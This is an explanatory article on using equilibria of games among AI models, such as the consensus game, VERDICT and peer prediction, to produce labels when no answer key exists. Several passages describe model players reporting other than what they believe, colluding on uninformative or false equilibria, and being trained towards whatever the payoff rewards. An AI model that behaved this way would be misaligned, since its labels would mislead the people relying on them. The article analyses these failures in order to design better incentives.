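# Equilibria of games among AI models as a source of reliable labels

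## Labels without an answer key, and what a game adds

In machine learning, a label is a judgment about an item, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed answer to a physics question. Developers use labels to evaluate models, by counting how many answers are labeled correct, and to train them, by rewarding those answers. Most labels come from an answer key or from a person who can look up the answer. But nobody has the answer key to an open research problem, and few people have time to check every claim in a long AI-written report. Each of these items still has a right label, which researchers call the ground truth, and nobody has access to it.

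One way to get labels without an answer key is to have several AI models play a game. Each model answers the question, and a rule scores it on how its answer relates to the other models' answers, not on whether it is true. The models adjust their answers to raise their scores until none can do better by changing its answer alone. This state is called an equilibrium, and the answers the models give there serve as the labels. Economists and computer scientists worked out similar rules in the mid-2000s for paying people who grade one another's work or label data.

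### Why one labeller is not enough

The obvious alternative is to ask one good judge, usually a human expert. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent measure of how well that works. Faculty and graduate researchers re-examined 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. In 194 cases the question or its reference solution was at fault, in 95 the automatic grader had rejected a right answer, and only 19 were the model's own mistakes. One defective question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without fixing a convention, and the two common conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four. The sample is skewed towards faulty items, because on four of the benchmarks the auditors looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The count therefore does not mean that most answer keys are wrong,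 but it does mean that when a strong model and the key disagree, the key deserves at least as much suspicion as the model.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *TheoPhysEval*, for which they collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists. They at first marked several answers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. When the specialists looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of those cases the model's answer was right.

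Those questions have definite answers, so a second look can settle them, but on other questions people disagree about the right answer. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), one of the researchers and a professional annotation team each labelled the same 90 items in an astronomy pilot and agreed on fewer than half. Their kappa was 0.17, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researcher was not an astronomy expert, which may explain part of the gap, but labels that disagree this much can't serve as a reference for checking any judge.

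A single AI model is a cheaper judge, but it has its own faults. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong model judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, yet favoured answers for their position, length or resemblance to the judge's own output. For *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers at Yale and IBM tested fourteen model judges on work by AI research agents, systems that search for sources and write reports. The team planted one known error in a copy of each piece of work and checked whether the judge scored the original higher. The best judge did so for 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in the final report, though stronger models have appeared since. Ties counted as failures, so these figures are not comparable with a coin toss. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad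 Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines still treat a model judge's output as ground truth or correct it with rules of thumb.

### The parts of a game

A player in these games is a model or one role of a model, so the same model can be one player when it writes answers and another when it judges them. Each player starts with a private signal, which is its own judgment of the right label. It then submits a report, which may differ from the signal. Each player tries to maximize its payoff, a number that a formula usually computes from the reports alone. A strategy is any rule for turning signals into reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, write player i's signal as Aᵢ* and its report as Aᵢ. An honest player sets Aᵢ = Aᵢ*, while a deceptive one reports some other function of its signal.

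Saying that a model "tries" to earn a payoff is shorthand for a mechanical procedure that doesn't require the model to care about points. During training, an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When the model is in use, an algorithm can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust, over several rounds, the probabilities the model gives to a list of candidate answers.

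A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option at random a third of the time. Every strategy earns the same on average against such an opponent, so neither player gains by switching.

That definition leaves open how players reach an equilibrium. They commonly do so through no-regret learning, in which a player updates its strategy after each of many rounds. Its regret after T rounds is the total it would have earned with the best single fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, minus the total it did earn. The learning is no-regret if regret divided by T shrinks to zero or below as T grows. When both players learn this way in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach the set of Nash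 equilibria, as *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) recounts. In other games the guarantee is weaker, and the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The result concerns the whole record, and according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) it does not imply that the strategies in the latest round settle down.

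The difference matters for labels because players rewarded for agreement win or lose together, so their game is not zero-sum. Two players who both say "correct" in odd rounds and "incorrect" in even rounds always earn the reward and have no regret, but their labels do not depend on the items.

### Paying two labellers to agree

Suppose two players label proposed answers, half of which are right. Each player's signal matches the truth 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. A rule pays each player 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they differ. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe analyse this rule, usually called output agreement, in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025). Each cell of the table gives the average payoff, which is the same for both players.

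| | Partner is honest | Partner always says "correct" | Partner always says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always says "correct" | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "incorrect" | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Two honest players match when both signals are right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), so they match with probability 0.58. A player that always says "correct" matches an honest partner half the time. Honesty is therefore the better reply to an honest partner, and the top-left cell is a Nash equilibrium. This is the truthful equilibrium, in which every player reports its private signal.

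This equilibrium exists only if the signals are informative enough. A player that sees "correct" or "incorrect" must think it more likely than not that its partner saw the same label. Frongillo and colleagues write this condition as Pr[H | H] > 0.5 and Pr[L | L] > 0.5, where H is a high signal ("correct") and L is a low one ("incorrect"). Signals no better than a coin toss fail the condition. Good signals can also fail it when one label is far more common than the other, because a player that sees the rarer label may then do better by reporting the common one.

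The table has two more equilibria. If the partner always says "correct", a player that does the same scores 1, twice what it would score by being honest, and the same holds for "incorrect". These equilibria are uninformative because the reports do not depend on the item. Frongillo and colleagues prove that output agreement always has them, whatever the signals look like. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, observed that truth-telling also typically does not score highest under the original form of peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it helps to predict another player's report.

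The table omits the case where both players report the opposite of what they believe. They match 58% of the time, as often as honest players do, but 70% of their labels are wrong. A player that switched to honesty while the other did not would match only 42% of the time, so neither gains by switching.

An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily true. Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Crowd & Prejudice*, turned this point into an impossibility result. They imagine a professor who leaves all the exam grading to teaching assistants, who expect a reward for agreeing with one another. If each assistant expects the others to favour neat handwriting, each does best to favour it too, even one who knows the subject well. Suppose that honest assistants in one class and handwriting-followers in another produce grades with the same statistical pattern. A mechanism that receives only the grades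 must treat the two groups alike, so it must be wrong about one of them. The remedy in their model is a small amount of gold-standard data, meaning items whose correct labels the mechanism already has.

The same reasoning makes agreement among AI models weak evidence on its own that their labels are correct. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, two leading models from different companies gave identical labels to 67 of the 90 items, far more than the two human annotators agreed on. Without reference labels to check against, the models' agreement could mean that they judged the items well or that they share a bias.

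### The baseline: a majority vote

A game has to improve on simpler methods, the simplest of which is to ask several labellers and take the most common answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the mathematics of majority voting to the Marquis de Condorcet. His 1785 theorem assumes that voters are each right with the same probability, above one half, and independently of one another. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty.

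If three labellers are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the factor 3 counts the possible dissenters. The majority is right in both cases, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. The same calculation for five labellers gives 83.7%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If three labellers are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

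These calculations multiply probabilities, which requires conditional independence, meaning that given the truth, one labeller's mistake carries no information about another's. If R₁ and R₂ are the events that the first and second labellers are right, and x is the true label, the condition is P(R₁ and R₂ | x) = P(R₁ | x) × P(R₂ | x), with the matching product for larger groups. Labellers who never communicate can still violate this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to go wrong together, although none influences another. Two models that learned from the same web pages are in a similar position.

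A made-up case shows how much correlated errors can reduce the accuracy of a vote. Suppose 80% of the items are ordinary, and each labeller is right on 85% of them, while the other 20% are misleading, and each labeller is right on only 10% of them. Each labeller is then right 70% of the time overall. But when one errs, a second also errs 60% of the time, compared with 30% under conditional independence. A majority vote of three such labellers is right 75.7% of the time, below the 78.4% that independent errors would give. Adding more voters can't raise this above 80%, because a larger group is more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that voting among real model judges gained little because their errors were correlated.

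A game can change the reports that a vote would take as given, by giving a player a reason to reveal what it believes or to drop an answer that nothing in the other reports supports. But a game takes more computation and introduces bad equilibria, which a plain vote among labellers with no stake in the outcome does not have.

### Three uses of the output

The requirements for a game depend on how its output is used. The most direct use is to choose an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Game Theory Can Make AI More Correct and Efficient* describes the consensus game, in which a language model's answer-writing mode and its answer-judging mode each earn a point when they agree and lose points for straying too far from their initial beliefs. After about 1,000 rounds on one question, the system gives the answer the two modes have settled on. Every label matters in this use because the user sees only that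 answer.

Label errors matter less when scoring a model. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 80%, and the labels come from the three-way vote above, which is wrong at random 21.6% of the time. The measured scores are then about 72.7% and 67.0%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to under 6, but the better model still comes out ahead given enough questions, because random mistakes average out. Mistakes that favour one model's style can reverse the ranking, even with many questions.

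Labels can also serve as a training reward, in which case errors in the labels affect what the model learns. Qiu, Carroll and Allen use the same peer-prediction scores to rank models and to train them. For training, they pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and teach a model to prefer the former. Such training moves a model towards whatever the payoff rewards, so it can end in an uninformative equilibrium. Ansari and colleagues similarly warn that when developers optimise for flawed benchmarks, they can reinforce wrong behaviour and penalise correct reasoning.

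Researchers disagree about which game, if any, gives labels good enough for these uses. Some games reward agreement but keep the players close to their first opinions. Others score a report higher the better it helps to predict the other reports. A third kind has the players argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that a weak judge can follow a contest better than it can check an answer alone. Some researchers doubt all of these schemes. The dispute is about whether different models' mistakes are independent enough, whether play reaches the truthful equilibrium and stays there, and whether the resulting labels beat a majority vote or one good labeller at the same cost.

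## Rewarding agreement while holding players to their first opinions

One way to address the uninformative equilibria of output agreement is to penalize each player for moving away from its first opinion, so that players earn more for agreeing near their starting points than far from them. This assumes that language models' first opinions, though possibly inconsistent, contain more truth than error. If so, the nearest point of agreement should be a better label than either opinion alone.

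### Two ways of querying one model

The best-known game of this kind is the consensus game, introduced in *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023). One model plays both roles under different prompts, as a generator that writes answers and a discriminator that judges them. *Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) tested two small models on four benchmarks and found that the generator and discriminator disagreed on 46% to 69% of questions.

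Jacob and colleagues expect reconciliation to help because the two queries fail for different reasons. Generation goes wrong when the model spreads its probability over many contradictory answers, and judging goes wrong when the model's stated confidence is unreliable or the wording of the question sways it. An answer that does well on both queries has therefore passed two partly different tests. The method needs no training or human labels.

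The game starts with a coin toss that only the generator sees. On heads the generator must pick a correct answer from a fixed list of candidates, and on tails an incorrect one. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which way the coin fell. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Write v for the coin's value ("correct" or "incorrect"), y for an answer, G(y | v) for the probability that the generator picks y, and D(v | y) for the probability that the discriminator guesses v. Each player's average payoff is then

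u = ½ Σ_v Σ_y G(y | v) × D(v | y).

The coin toss already improves on output agreement. A discriminator that always says "correct" matches the coin only half the time, so it earns ½ on average, while two players who use the answers to communicate the result of the toss can earn 1.

### The Nairobi equilibrium

The coin does not stop the players from agreeing on a false answer. Suppose the question is where Barack Obama was born. The generator sends "Nairobi" when instructed to answer correctly and "Honolulu" when instructed to answer incorrectly, and the discriminator labels "Nairobi" correct and "Honolulu" incorrect. Both players earn the full payoff of 1, and neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this false labeling is a Nash equilibrium.

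Jacob and colleagues respond with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a policy G and a starting policy G₁ it is Σ_y G(y) × log(G(y) / G₁(y)). It is zero when the two are identical and grows as G puts weight on answers that G₁ thought unlikely. The payoffs become

u_G = ½ Σ_v Σ_y G(y | v) × D(v | y) − λ_G × KL(G, G₁)

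u_D = ½ Σ_v Σ_y G(y | v) × D(v | y) − λ_D × KL(D, D₁)

where λ sets the price of moving. The generator pays the penalty separately for each value of the coin, and the discriminator pays it separately for each answer. An equilibrium of this modified game is a regularised equilibrium.

The starting policies come from rescaling the model's own probabilities. For example, a model that tends to judge answers correct might give two candidates probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of being correct. The method divides each answer's probability of "correct" by the total for "correct" across all candidates, and does the same for "incorrect". It then rescales the two results for each answer so that they sum to 1. The starting discriminator calls the first answer correct with probability 0.61 and the second with probability 0.41, so it favors the first even though the model rated both as probably correct. A similar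 step lowers the starting probability of answers that the generator gives whether the prompt asks for a correct answer or an incorrect one.

### One update, worked through

The language model does no further work once the starting policies exist. The players then run a no-regret procedure on the stored probabilities. After t rounds the generator's score for an answer is half the discriminator's average probability of guessing the coin's value from it:

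Q(y | v) = (1 / 2t) × [D₁(v | y) + … + D_t(v | y)].

The next policy is

G_{t+1}(y | v) ∝ exp{ [Q(y | v) + λ log G₁(y | v)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] },

where η is a learning rate and ∝ means "proportional to", so that dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The discriminator uses the same formula with the roles exchanged. As t grows, 1/(ηt) vanishes and the formula becomes

G(y | v) ∝ G₁(y | v) × exp(Q(y | v) / λ).

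The long-run policy is the first opinion, reweighted by how well each answer gets through to the other player.

For example, suppose the coin lands on "correct" and the generator has two candidate answers, with initial probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The discriminator, held fixed here, calls the first correct with probability 0.70 and the second with probability 0.40, so Q is 0.35 for the first and 0.20 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the setting in all the main experiments, the weights are 0.4 × e^3.5 = 13.2 and 0.6 × e^2 = 4.4. The first answer's probability rises from 0.40 to 13.2 / 17.7, or about 0.75, and overtakes the second's.

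The generator gets there gradually. With η also at 0.1, the first update gives the first answer a probability of 0.50, because the 1/(ηt) term is still large and flattens the probabilities. The first answer's probability rises to 0.63 after 100 rounds and 0.745 after 5,000, the number of rounds in the experiments.

### How firmly the penalty holds

At λ = 0.1, players are held only loosely to their first opinions. Q lies between 0 and ½, so the factor exp(Q/λ) lies between 1 and e^5, about 148. If the discriminator fully accepts one answer and rejects its only rival, the generator's probability for the accepted answer can rise from 1% to 60%.

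The penalty also leaves the Nairobi equilibrium in place for many questions. Suppose Honolulu and Nairobi are the only candidates and both players initially favor Honolulu, the correct answer, 60–40. Solving the two long-run formulas together at λ = 0.1 gives two stable equilibria. In one, both players put more than 99% on Honolulu as the correct answer, and in the other they put about 99% on Nairobi. A generator in the false equilibrium that returned to its first opinion would reduce its penalty by about 0.09 but lose about 0.29 in agreement, so it keeps favoring Nairobi. The false equilibrium disappears only when λ exceeds roughly 0.17.

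The starting point keeps play away from Nairobi in this example. Both players lean towards Honolulu at first, so every update does too. Zhang and colleagues prove that the unpenalised game has more than one equilibrium. For a variant that rewards the players for ranking the candidates in the same order, they count one equilibrium for every possible order, or 24 for a question with four options. Because there are several equilibria, they too tie play to the model's initial policies.

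The formal guarantees do not settle which equilibrium the players reach. Jacob and colleagues show that regret grows only logarithmically, but this guarantee covers the history of play, while the labels come from the final policies. Adding a small extra term to the penalty would make the final policies provably converge to a regularised Nash equilibrium, but the team left it out because play converged well in practice. In a case study by Zhang and colleagues, however, the original procedure fluctuated for about 3,000 rounds before the players agreed. Their own version, in which each player responds only to the other's latest policy, typically took fewer than 100.

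### What the Consensus Game achieved in 2023

The experiments used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which were small even for their time. The scores are therefore dated, but the comparisons between methods are still informative. In the table, "usual ranking" picks the answer the model is most likely to write, the two "starting" columns use the rescaled policies before any play, and "equilibrium" uses the discriminator's final policy. ARC-Challenge has grade-school science questions, RACE-High tests reading comprehension, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and HHH has 200 questions on helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

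| Benchmark and model | Usual ranking | Starting generator | Starting discriminator | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 7B | 47.3 | 56.5 | 42.7 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 13B | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High, 13B | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| MMLU, 7B | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU, 13B | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| HHH, 13B | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The headline result is an 11-point gain on ARC-Challenge, which put the 7B model ahead of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, at 53.0. But rescaling alone raises the generator's score from 47.3 to 56.5, and the game adds the last 1.8 points. Jacob and colleagues tested twelve pairs of model and multiple-choice benchmark, and in ten of them the equilibrium beat the better of its two starting policies, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. The gain is modest but consistent, and a user without an answer key would not know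 which starting policy was better.

The exceptions are MMLU with the 7B model, where the equilibrium scored half a point below the plain discriminator, and HHH with the 13B model, where it scored 8.1 points below. On HHH the discriminator was much stronger than the generator, and rewarding agreement pulled it towards the generator's answers. Raising λ to 1 for the discriminator and lowering it to 0.01 for the generator increased the score to 70.6. To choose those values in advance, a user would have to know which player should be held more closely to its first opinions.

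The game made little difference on grade-school arithmetic (the GSM8K benchmark). The team sampled 20 worked solutions per question and compared a majority vote with a vote weighted by the equilibrium scores. The 7B model scored 14.7% with the plain vote and 15.1% with the weighted one, and the 13B model scored 22.5% and 23.0%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points across runs. MIT News' *Using ideas from game theory to improve the reliability of language models* reports that the system could not generate wrong answers to such problems. The game needs wrong answers because the discriminator can't infer how the coin fell if the generator behaves the same either way.

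The results also don't show that the Consensus Game is the best game of its type. Zhang and colleagues report that their version scored 59.6% on ARC-Challenge with the 7B model, against 58.3% for the Consensus Game, but 60.3% against 62.8% on RACE-High with the 13B model. They copied the Consensus Game's scores from the original paper, so their comparison does not replicate its results.

### VERDICT: three judges and one linear system

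The second method applies the same idea to numerical scores. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji et al., 2026) checks the reasoning of a model that answers questions about images. At each step the model proposes three possible continuations, and three judges score each one between 0 and 1. The visual judge checks whether the picture supports the step, the logical judge whether the step follows from earlier ones, and the contextual judge whether it stays on the question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B writes the reasoning and also serves as all three judges, with a different prompt for each.

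The judges never see one another's scores. A formula then treats the raw scores ŝ as first opinions and works out what the judges would report if each earned

−(s_i − average of the other two reports)² − λ_i × (s_i − ŝ_i)².

The first term charges judge i for standing apart from the others, and the second charges it for leaving its own score. The payoff is a downward parabola in s_i, so each judge has exactly one best reply:

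s_i = (average of the other two reports + λ_i ŝ_i) / (1 + λ_i).

These replies have a single common solution, so VERDICT has no counterpart to the Nairobi equilibrium. *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012), by Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren, studies a game with the same structure, in which people balance an inner opinion against their neighbours' opinions. It shows that repeated averaging leads to the game's unique Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium generally fails to minimise the players' total discomfort, because a person who refuses to move adds to the neighbours' discomfort. Neither the equilibrium nor the total discomfort depends on whether the opinions are true.

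Sinha and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for the visual judge, 1.0 for the logical judge and 0.8 for the contextual judge. Take raw scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 in that order. Multiplying out the three best replies gives a linear system:

2.5 s_V − 0.5 s_L − 0.5 s_C = 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35

−0.5 s_V + 2.0 s_L − 0.5 s_C = 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30

−0.5 s_V − 0.5 s_L + 1.8 s_C = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The solution is about 0.80, 0.54 and 0.77. The logical judge moves a long way towards the others, and they move a little towards it.

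VERDICT accepts a step if the average equilibrium score exceeds 0.6 and the spread, the average distance of the three scores from their mean, is below 0.1. Here the mean of 0.71 passes, but the spread of (0.096 + 0.163 + 0.067) / 3 = 0.109 fails. Three raw scores of 0.7 have the same average but no spread, so VERDICT accepts that step. Among the accepted steps, it takes the one with the highest mean. If none passes, which happens on about 15% of steps, it takes the one with the largest mean minus spread.

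### Does the equilibrium preserve the mean?

The equilibrium preserves the λ-weighted sum of the scores. In the example, adding the three equations gives 1.5 s_V + 1.0 s_L + 0.8 s_C = 2.37, which is the weighted sum of the raw scores. The main text of VERDICT states instead that the plain mean stays the same for any values of λ, so that the game only redistributes confidence around a fixed level. The example contradicts this, since the mean rises from 0.700 to 0.708. VERDICT derives the weighted result in its supplement, and reports there that the plain mean moved by less than 0.01 for every set of scores in the experiments.

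Larger shifts are easy to produce. In every case in the table, two judges give a score of 0.9 and one gives 0.3, and only the judge giving the low score changes.

| Judge who gives 0.3 | Equilibrium scores (visual, logical, contextual) | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.48, 0.76, 0.74 | 0.660 | 0.120 |
| Logical | 0.80, 0.54, 0.77 | 0.708 | 0.109 |
| Contextual | 0.82, 0.80, 0.58 | 0.733 | 0.100 |

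The mean drops by 0.04 when the visual judge dissents and rises by 0.03 when the contextual judge does. This happens because the general solution for the equilibrium mean is a weighted average of the raw scores, with weights of about 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. VERDICT therefore ranks steps by this average, which favours the visual judge.

When all three judges have the same λ, the equilibrium multiplies each judge's distance from the mean by 2λ / (3 + 2λ), which is 0.4 at λ = 1. A limit of 0.1 on the equilibrium spread is then the same test as a limit of 0.25 on the raw spread. The equilibrium can therefore add something beyond averaging and a disagreement check only if the judges have unequal λ.

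### What the equilibrium adds over averaging

Sinha and colleagues tested VERDICT on six visual question benchmarks. The unaided model averaged 66.31%. Choosing at random among three continuations gave 66.87%, choosing the one with the highest average raw score gave 68.70%, and VERDICT gave 70.15%. VERDICT took 3.8 times as long to run as the unaided model. Averaging the judges' scores accounts for 2.39 of the 3.84 points gained, and the equilibrium with its acceptance rule accounts for the other 1.45. VERDICT beat the unaided model on every benchmark, by 1.62 to 5.95 points, while each of the five specially trained critics did worse than the unaided model on at least two.

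Several ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method, help show where the extra gain comes from. One replaced the equilibrium scores with raw means and raw spreads under the same acceptance rule. This version scored 1.3 to 3.0 points below VERDICT on the four benchmarks with figures in the supplement. But the comparison favours the equilibrium, because raw spreads are about two and a half times as large, so the same limit of 0.1 is much stricter on them.

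A fairer test, which needs no disagreement threshold, measures how often a step from a wrong chain of reasoning shows more disagreement than a step from a right one. Chance gives 0.50. The equilibrium spread gave 0.65 and 0.66 on two benchmarks, while the variance of the raw scores gave 0.58 and 0.57. Disagreement after the equilibrium is therefore a better sign of wrong reasoning than disagreement in the raw scores, but it is still a weak one.

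On 3DSRBench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, swapping the λ values of the visual and contextual judges cut accuracy from 59.02% to 57.26%, below the 58.34% of plain averaging. The equilibrium beat averaging there only when the visual judge had the highest λ. The authors chose that order by intuition about visual tasks, which was right here. As with the Consensus Game on HHH, the benefit depends on knowledge from outside the game about which player to trust.

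Accuracy on that benchmark also depends heavily on the acceptance rule. Dropping the rejection step and ranking all three candidates by mean minus spread gave 60.31%, better than the full method. Lowering the required mean from 0.6 to almost zero raised accuracy by 9.7 points to 68.71%, compared with a gain of 2.9 points from the whole method at its default setting. Accuracy on the other five benchmarks was highest at 0.6, so the default is a sensible compromise, but finding the right setting for a new task requires labelled examples.

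### The limit set by the first opinions

Every equilibrium score in VERDICT is a weighted average of the raw scores, so it can't fall outside their range. If three judges each give 0.9 to a wrong step, the equilibrium is also 0.9, the spread is zero, and the step passes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this failure and leave its frequency to future work. It could well be common, since all three judges are the same model with different prompts and a gap in its knowledge affects each of them.

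The Consensus Game can push probabilities beyond their starting range without any new evidence. In the two-answer example, players that start 60–40 in favour of Nairobi end up more than 99% sure of it. A user who reads the final probability as the chance that the label is right will therefore be badly misled. Errors that the players share should show up on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 13B model's best equilibrium score was 39.83%, against 39.05% for its starting discriminator, a gain smaller than the 1 to 2 point variation between runs. The 7B model's equilibrium scored slightly below its starting generator.

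*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method of this kind. It treats each position in a text as a player and each word that could go there as an action. Each player's payoff is the log of the probability that a language model gives to that word in its context. On three question-answering benchmarks, equilibria computed from models that fill in blanks scored higher than ordinary text generators up to 18 times larger. The payoffs are still one model's probabilities, so a falsehood can be an equilibrium if the model gives each of its words a high probability.

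Letting models read one another's arguments removes the mathematical bound, because each model then computes a new opinion instead of averaging old ones. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tested this on medical diagnosis. Three copies of a model each named the most likely diseases for a set of symptoms, then revised their answers over five rounds after seeing one other copy's answer and explanation. In 77% of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the highest starting value. The figure was 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b.

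Yet Llama's copies settled on the correct disease in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models. The experiment covered ten diseases and is too small to rank the models, but it shows that opinions can move outside their starting range without ending nearer the truth. One proposed remedy is to have several different models play the game together, in the hope that one can supply information another lacks.

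## Paying for information instead of agreement

A second model can supply missing information only if it reports what it sees, and rewarding agreement can give it a reason not to. Suppose 90% of the answers to be labelled are correct, and each of two labellers is right about any answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. When one labeller judges an answer to be incorrect, it is more often wrong about a correct answer (0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all answers) than right about an incorrect one (0.1 × 0.8 = 8%). The answer is therefore correct with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the other labeller, if it reports its own judgment, will say "correct" with probability 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.2, or about 0.62. The first labeller is then more likely to agree with the second if it says "correct" than if it reports its own judgment.

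Under a rule that pays 1 for a match, the labeller earns 0.38 on average by reporting its signal and 0.62 by hiding it. Both labellers can work this out, so both label every answer "correct". Their labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest labeller. But they never flag a wrong answer, which the hidden signals would have helped them do. If three independent labellers all have the signal "incorrect" for the same answer, it is wrong with probability 0.88, even though each labeller, going by its own signal alone, should still guess that it is correct.

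Waggoner and Chen (2014) showed in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that players paid for agreement report common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. In an online game that paid two strangers for typing the same word about a picture, a player who recognised a woodcock might type "bird", because the partner might not know the species. Waggoner and Chen also proved that no payment rule without access to the truth can do much better unless its designer assumes something about how the players' information is related, so rules that pay for information depend heavily on such assumptions.

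### Turning a report into a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed the first such rule for human reviewers, the peer-prediction method. It illustrates the problem with an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller with an excellent record. She expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if the site pays her for agreeing with the next buyer, she will keep her bad experience to herself.

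Under their method, each reviewer still reports only a signal. The organiser uses it to forecast what another reviewer, the peer, will say, and pays the first reviewer according to how well the forecast fits the peer's actual report. In the labelling example, the forecast probability that the peer will say "correct" is 0.62 after a report of "incorrect" and 0.78 after a report of "correct". The labeller has no reason to bias its report towards the common label, because the forecast already accounts for how common that label is.

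Paying a forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome would reward exaggeration. A forecaster that expects "correct" with probability 0.62 would earn 0.53 on average by saying so and 0.62 by claiming to be certain. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating its real probabilities, and only by doing so. The logarithmic rule is the simplest such rule and gives a score of ln r(k), where r(k) is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome k that occurred. If the forecaster's real probabilities are p, stating r instead lowers its expected score by KL(p, r), the same divergence that serves as the penalty in the consensus game, so it does best by stating p. The quadratic rule, which gives a score of 2r(k) − Σ_j r(j)², is also strictly proper.

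The logarithmic rule gives these payments in the labelling example:

| | Peer says "correct" | Peer says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller reports "correct" | −0.24 | −1.53 |
| Labeller reports "incorrect" | −0.49 | −0.96 |

A labeller with the signal "incorrect" expects a payment of −0.67 if it is honest and −0.74 if it reports "correct". With the signal "correct", it expects −0.52 if it is honest and −0.59 if it lies. All the payments are negative, but the organiser can add a constant to them or multiply them by any positive number without changing which report is best.

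Miller and colleagues prove that this works generally. If the peer is honest, the forecast computed from a labeller's honest report matches what the labeller believes about the peer, given its own signal. A strictly proper rule gives that forecast the highest expected score. Honest reporting is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player that deviates alone does worse on average.

The reward for looking at an item can be small. When its peer is honest, a labeller that always says "correct" without looking earns only 0.019 less per item than one that looks and reports honestly. If looking costs c, the organiser has to multiply the payments by more than c / 0.019, or about 53c, to make looking worthwhile. Miller and colleagues show that a large enough multiplier always exists.

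The method does not remove the uninformative equilibria. If the peer always says "correct", the table pays the labeller −0.24 for "correct" and −0.49 for "incorrect", so the labeller does best to say "correct" too. Both then earn −0.24, while two honest labellers average −0.56. With at least three labellers, the organiser can subtract from each one's score the score of another labeller whose score it cannot influence. The payments then sum to zero, so the group as a whole cannot gain by colluding. Always saying "correct" remains an equilibrium, though it no longer pays everyone more than honesty. Waggoner and Chen argue that such equilibria are virtually unavoidable when nobody can verify the answers.

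### What the organiser has to know

To turn a report into a forecast, the organiser must know how common each label is and how often labellers make mistakes. The labellers must believe the same figures, an assumption economists call a common prior. Even small differences in these beliefs can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose the organiser uses the payments in the table above, but a labeller believes that only half of the answers are correct. When an answer looks right to this labeller, it expects its peer to report "incorrect" with probability 0.32. The payments make "incorrect" the better report whenever that probability exceeds 0.30, so the labeller reports "incorrect".

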